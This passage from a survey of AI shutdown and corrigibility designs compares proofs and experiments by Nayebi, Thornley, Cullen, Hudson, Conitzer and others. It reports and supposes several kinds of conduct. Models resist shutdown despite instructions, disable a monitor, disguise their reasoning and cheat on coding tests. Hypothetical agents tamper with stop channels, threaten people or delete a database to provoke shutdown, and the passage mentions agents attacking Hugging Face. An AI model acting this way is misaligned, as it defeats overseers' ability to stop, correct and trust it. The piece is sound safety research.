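The agent adds up the scores using weights that are far enough apart for the order to hold. Suppose the task score runs from −1 to 1 and the weights are 7, 5, 4, 3 and 1. Acting without approval lowers the deference score from 1 to −1, which subtracts 14 points from the total. The most the agent could gain is 13 points: 8 for truthfulness, 3 for caution and 2 for the task. This works only because the task score has a limit. If finishing the job could add 50 points, the agent could raise its total by acting without approval.

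Nayebi proves that such an agent will wait for approval, preserve the switch and tell the truth in a single round of the off-switch game. Another theorem extends the guarantee to many rounds, to helpers that inherit the same scores, and to scores that the agent has learned imperfectly. However, its conditions on the weights can hold only if the agent values a reward one step away at less than an eleventh of the same reward now, which excludes almost any agent that can plan. The theorem also multiplies the learning errors by a factor that grows with the length of the task. Under those conditions, the factor is at least 133 for three steps and about 2.6 billion for ten. The theorem therefore gives little assurance that the agent would work as intended on long tasks, though it doesn't show that the agent would fail.

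Nayebi also proves that people will be no worse off with the agent, provided that the overseer is vigilant. She must refuse every action that she has reason to think would be worse than stopping. Nayebi calls this assumption mild, but Anthropic's testers approved 86.4% of plainly dangerous commands. Suppose half of an agent's proposals are worth +10 and half are worth −20. A vigilant overseer allows only the good ones, for an average of 5 per proposal. An overseer who stops 13.6% of the bad ones and 3% of the good ones gets

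0.97 × 0.5 × 10 − 0.864 × 0.5 × 20 ≈ −3.8

The arrangement still does harm even though the agent is honest and obedient. Nayebi accepts the general point and separately proves that an agent can be corrigible without being beneficial. The design also in effect requires confirmation of every action, so it risks approval fatigue.

Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, propose a stricter ranking. Task success matters only between options that are equal on shutdown, just as the second letter matters in alphabetical order only when the first letters are the same. No amount of task success can make up for evading a shutdown, so the task score doesn't need a limit. Shutting down must rank higher if the person has asked for it, and staying on must rank higher if she has asked for that. Benavoli and colleagues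 show that this satisfies the requirements of the shutdown problem in theory, but they concede that an agent would find such a preference hard to learn from examples of people's choices.

The main objection to absolute rules is that they give an agent a reason to look for loopholes. As *Absolutist AI* acknowledges, designers then have to specify the rules precisely and train the agent to follow them reliably, which is much of the problem they were trying to avoid. Telling a model that a rule has priority may not work. Benavoli and colleagues cite an experiment by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues, who put an instruction to allow shutdown in the system prompt, which normally takes precedence over what the user types. Most models were more likely to resist shutdown than when the instruction came from the user.

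Nayebi replies that the remaining work is ordinary machine learning, since developers only have to train accurate measures of honesty, impact and so on. That may be right, but it's a large job. Nayebi notes that existing measures work for conversations of about 4,000 tokens (roughly 3,000 words), while agents may run for hours.

### No preference between runs of different length

Thornley's theorems about the shutdown problem assume that an agent either prefers one of two outcomes or finds them exactly equal. *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (Thornley, 2025) proposes training agents that don't fit this assumption. POST stands for Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories, where a trajectory is everything that happens in a run up to shutdown. A POST agent chooses the better of two runs of the same length but has no preference between a short run and a long one, meaning it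 chooses between them at random.

Thornley proves that POST, together with some other conditions, makes an agent neutral, meaning it won't give up anything to make one run length more likely than another. Resisting shutdown usually takes some time or effort, so a neutral agent shouldn't do it.

In a hypothetical case, an agent moving a company's records earns 10 points if it finishes and 4 if somebody stops it halfway. The chance of a stop is 50%. The agent could first tamper with the channel that carries stop requests, which would take effort worth 1 point and cut that chance to 10%.

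| Choice | Score if stopped | Score if it finishes | Average, with the changed chances | Average, with the chances fixed at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves the channel alone | 4 | 10 | 7.0 | 7.0 |
| Tampers with it | 3 | 9 | 8.4 | 6.0 |

An ordinary agent tampers with the shutdown channel because its expected score is 8.4 if it tampers and 7 if it doesn't. A neutral agent ignores how tampering changes its chance of being stopped. It leaves the channel alone because tampering lowers its score by one point whether it is stopped or finishes.

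Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, trained agents to behave like this. Some of the agents moved around a small grid collecting coins. In one grid, an agent has time to reach a coin worth 2 before it shuts down, or it can press a button that delays shutdown and collect a coin worth 4. The reward for a run has two parts:

1. The agent earns the coins it collected as a share of the most it could have collected in a run of that length. Two out of two therefore counts the same as four out of four.
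2. Over a series of 32 runs, the reward for a given length falls each time the agent repeats it. With the discount of 0.9 that Cullen and colleagues used, an agent that has chosen long runs three more times than short ones earns only 73% as much (0.9³) for another perfect long run as for a perfect short one.

The agent therefore does best by choosing the two lengths about equally often and collecting as much as it can in each. Cullen and colleagues scored the mixing from 0, for an agent that always chose the same length, to 1, for an even split. On new grids, ordinary agents scored 0 and the specially trained ones about 0.75, which means choosing one length roughly 79% of the time. The specially trained agents also collected 74% of the coins available for the length they had chosen, compared with 67% and 64% for two kinds of ordinary agent. The researchers had not expected them to collect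 more, and suggest that acting randomly kept them from learning the training grids too closely.

They then gave a small language model similar choices in writing. In 1,000 test prompts, the ordinary version always chose the long run. The specially trained version chose 436 long runs and 564 short ones, and took the better coin every time. It matters more whether such training stops a model from giving something up to influence its own shutdown. The table combines that experiment with two from a later version of *Towards Shutdownable Agents*.

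| Model | Ways to influence shutdown | Rate without the training | Rate with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | Influencing a human overseer | 91% | 47% |
| Qwen3-8B | Paying to make longer runs likelier | 62% | 30% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Paying to make longer runs likelier | 42% | 23% |

The first row is weak evidence, because a model that had learned to answer at random would choose each of two options about half the time. The other two rows are stronger evidence, since both models finished well below half. Qwen also behaved much as the theory predicts in the control tests. It was close to indifferent when influencing shutdown had no downside, and it favoured influencing shutdown when that improved the result for every length of run. The larger Llama model became reluctant to influence shutdown even when doing so improved every result, which is safe but suggests that it had learned a cruder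 rule.

Rates of 30% and 23% are far too high for a safeguard, but they are average probabilities. After training, influencing shutdown was the most likely answer on only about 1% of prompts for Qwen and none for Llama. The models would therefore have chosen it quite often if their answers were drawn at random according to their probabilities, as is common, but almost never if they always gave their most likely answer. All three models are small by current standards, and they were answering multiple-choice questions, not working as agents.

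Thorstad's main objection is that POST makes agents less useful. If the long run offered a thousand coins and the short run offered two, a POST agent would still choose the short run about half the time. Thorstad compares such an agent to someone who argues that he'll be richer if he doesn't pay his taxes, whether or not he goes to jail, and forgets that not paying makes jail more likely.

Thornley replies that a neutral agent can still be useful when how long it runs isn't entirely up to it. The agent treats the chance of shutdown as fixed and does the best job it can, like the agent that leaves the stop channel alone. Cullen and colleagues have not yet tested this. It's a good reply for stops that people send, but a neutral agent also wouldn't go to even a little trouble to avoid an accidental shutdown, so its owner might have to plug it in before its battery ran out.

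POST doesn't prevent an agent from creating helpers that lack the same neutrality. A reply published with *Towards Shutdownable Agents* concedes this but argues that copies of a neutral agent would also be neutral. It adds that an agent wouldn't give anything up to hide its attempts to create other kinds of helpers, so people would probably notice them. This makes the design safer than one in which the agent has a reason to hide those attempts, but it again depends on people watching for them.

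### The corrigibility transformation

Hudson also wants to remove the reason to tamper, but by rewriting the agent's goal rather than its preferences about time. The method, the corrigibility transformation, works like this:

1. Designers let the agent refuse, at no cost, any shutdown or change of goal that arrives through an official channel.
2. For each possible action, the agent estimates what it would earn under its original goal if it took that action and refused all such requests.
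3. It receives that amount as soon as it chooses the action, whether it refuses requests or accepts them.
4. It receives a small bonus for accepting them.
5. It considers only the reward for its current choice, so it has no future rewards to protect.

In the decision about moving records, the agent now has four options. With a bonus of 0.1, they score as follows.

| Choice | Original goal | Transformed goal |
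|---|---|---|
| Leaves the channel alone and refuses stops | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| Leaves the channel alone and accepts stops | 7.0 | 10.1 |
| Tampers and refuses stops | 9.0 | 9.0 |
| Tampers and accepts stops | 8.4 | 9.1 |

Under the original goal, the agent does best by refusing a stop and worst by quietly accepting one. The transformed goal instead favors working and accepting a stop if one comes. Tampering wastes effort because the agent could already refuse without it, and refusing loses the bonus.

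Hudson proves that the transformation works for almost any goal that doesn't include the agent's survival as an end in itself, and that it doesn't reduce performance before the first request arrives. The agent will also let people interrupt an action partway through. A version for agents that create helpers assumes that designers already know which actions would create a helper that resists correction. The transformation also doesn't discourage tampering that has no downside for the agent, so the people who build the stop channel must ensure that disrupting it has at least a slight downside.

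In one of Hudson's grid experiments, the agent had to pass one official and one unofficial source of shutdown signals, and was supposed to disable only the unofficial one. Agents with the transformed goal usually did so, while ordinary agents almost never did. Neither extra rewards for accepting an update nor forcing the agent to accept official updates solved the problem. Hudson explains that an agent that can't refuse a request has a reason to prevent people from sending it.

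Hudson also tried the idea on three language models by describing the transformed goal in the prompt, without any training. The models had to pass coding tests, which they could do only by cheating. A second model, the monitor, would read their reasoning and, if it found that they meant to cheat, shut them down before they could submit any code.

| | Ordinary goal, able to disable the monitor | Transformed goal |
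|---|---|---|
| Disabled the monitor | 73.4% | 1.0% |
| Tried to disguise their reasoning | 17.3% | 0.1% |
| Cheated | 87.0% | 92.2% |

The results in the first two rows are impressive, but Hudson didn't test a prompt that just told the models to leave the monitor alone. Such a prompt might have worked nearly as well as the transformation, since clearer instructions alone eliminated resistance to shutdown in the Google DeepMind tests that Thorstad describes.

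In the third row, the models stopped trying to avoid shutdown but kept cheating, because the transformation deliberately leaves the original goal in place. The outcome was good because the monitor caught nearly all the cheating. An overseer like Anthropic's testers would have let most of it through. Hudson also warns that an agent can do significant damage before anyone sends a request, and that whoever controls the official channel can use a beneficial agent for private ends.

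### Agents whose main goal is to be shut down

With the designs discussed so far, a harmful agent can continue until somebody objects. Another approach is to make shutdown the agent's main goal, so that it stops by itself. In 2016, Jarryd Martin and colleagues described such an agent in a mathematical model. According to *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents*, it would try to shut down immediately if possible.

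Such an agent is useful only if it can't easily reach the switch. Simon Goldstein and Pamela Robinson discuss two ways of arranging this, as Conitzer (2026) describes in *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI*. People can offer the agent access to the switch in exchange for completed work, or they can set things up so that it can reach the switch only if it has developed dangerous abilities. Conitzer develops the second idea into a "safety valve", which opens when an AI turns out to be more capable than its developers expected:

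1. The agent's main goal is to press a shutdown button. If it can't, its second goal is to be helpful.
2. It works inside an inner sandbox, an isolated environment that keeps it away from the button. Developers make this sandbox weak on purpose, so that any ability they would worry about is enough to get out.
3. The button is just outside, and works quickly and reliably.
4. An outer sandbox, as strong as developers can make it, separates the agent and the button from everything else.

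For example, developers who worry that an agent will gain unrestricted access to the web could set up a public website and tell the agent that a single visit will shut it down. To guard against manipulation, they could let the agent reach a shutdown button by solving puzzles about what other people are thinking that are easier than manipulating someone. If OpenAI's agents had wanted to shut down in July and a website like this had existed, the first one to reach the internet could have stopped itself before attacking Hugging Face, without anyone needing to read the alerts.

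The most serious objection is that the agent may provoke its own shutdown. Thornley's First Theorem also implies that an agent that prefers a pressed button will try to get someone to press it. Suppose the agent would be shut down next month if it finished its work, but staff would switch it off in five minutes if it deleted a customer's database. It then has a reason to delete the database, and it could also threaten to do so.

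Conitzer proposes making the button easier to reach than anything harmful, and specifying that the agent should shut down quickly and with little effect on the world. This helps if the developers have thought of every dangerous ability. If they've missed one, the agent may be able to do harm but not reach the button. Its main goal, being shut down, then makes it more dangerous, because it could achieve that goal by frightening people. Conitzer also worries that an agent might create other AI systems to make sure it stays off, or delay its shutdown while it arranges better conditions.

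Conitzer offers an informal proof that developers using the safety valve would never create a dangerous AI, if four things are true for every dangerous level of ability:

- Some lower level of ability is enough to get out of the inner sandbox.
- Developers finish testing an AI somewhere between those two levels before trying anything more powerful.
- That AI leaves the inner sandbox and presses the button immediately.
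- The developers then stop building more powerful systems.

Conitzer calls these assumptions rather strong and uses them to show how much could go wrong. The last may be the hardest to meet, because a company whose agent keeps shutting itself down has a commercial reason to strengthen the inner sandbox and try again. If nothing bad happens, normalisation of deviance could soon make this routine.

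The agent might also waste time looking for a way out, though Conitzer thinks designers could make it give up after a short while. Or it might work well for years, until people depend on it, and then find a way to shut down. Conitzer therefore prefers puzzles that an agent either solves at once or never solves. He reports no experiments and recommends the safety valve only alongside other safeguards.

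A milder way to make an agent stop by itself is to limit how far ahead its goal extends. *Towards Shutdownable Agents* mentions a 2022 proposal by Dalrymple for goals that lead an agent to prefer shutdown after a certain period. This is like an expiring permission, except that the time limit is part of the agent's goal instead of a rule that another service enforces. The time limit restricts how long a forgotten agent runs, but a harmful agent could continue until the period ended.

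### Obeying a request or stopping without one

The first six designs in this table give an agent a reason to obey a stop request, or remove its reasons to resist one. Someone still has to send the request, or set up a monitor to send it. Only the last two designs can make an agent stop when nobody has noticed anything wrong.

| Kind | Design | If nobody sends a request | Evidence so far | What people must still do |
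|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obeys a request | Utility indifference | Keeps working | Proof under strong assumptions; known failures | Press the button, keep it working and look for helpers |
| Obeys a request | Safely interruptible learning | Keeps working | Proof for Q-learning | Notice danger and interrupt |
| Obeys a request | Nayebi's five ranked scores | Waits for approval before each action | Strong proof for one decision, weak for long tasks | Judge every proposed action well |
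| Obeys a request | Absolute priority for shutdown | Keeps working | Theory | Send the request and define what counts as evading it |
| Obeys a request | No preference about run length | Keeps working | Small models influenced shutdown about half as often | Send the request and watch for new helpers |
| Obeys a request | Corrigibility transformation | Keeps working | Proofs, grid experiments and prompting tests | Catch bad behaviour, send the request and protect the channel |
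| Stops without one | Shutdown as the main goal, with a safety valve | Stops if it can reach the button | Informal argument | Anticipate dangerous abilities and heed each shutdown |
| Stops without one | Goal with a time limit | Stops when the time is up | Proposal | Choose a suitable limit |
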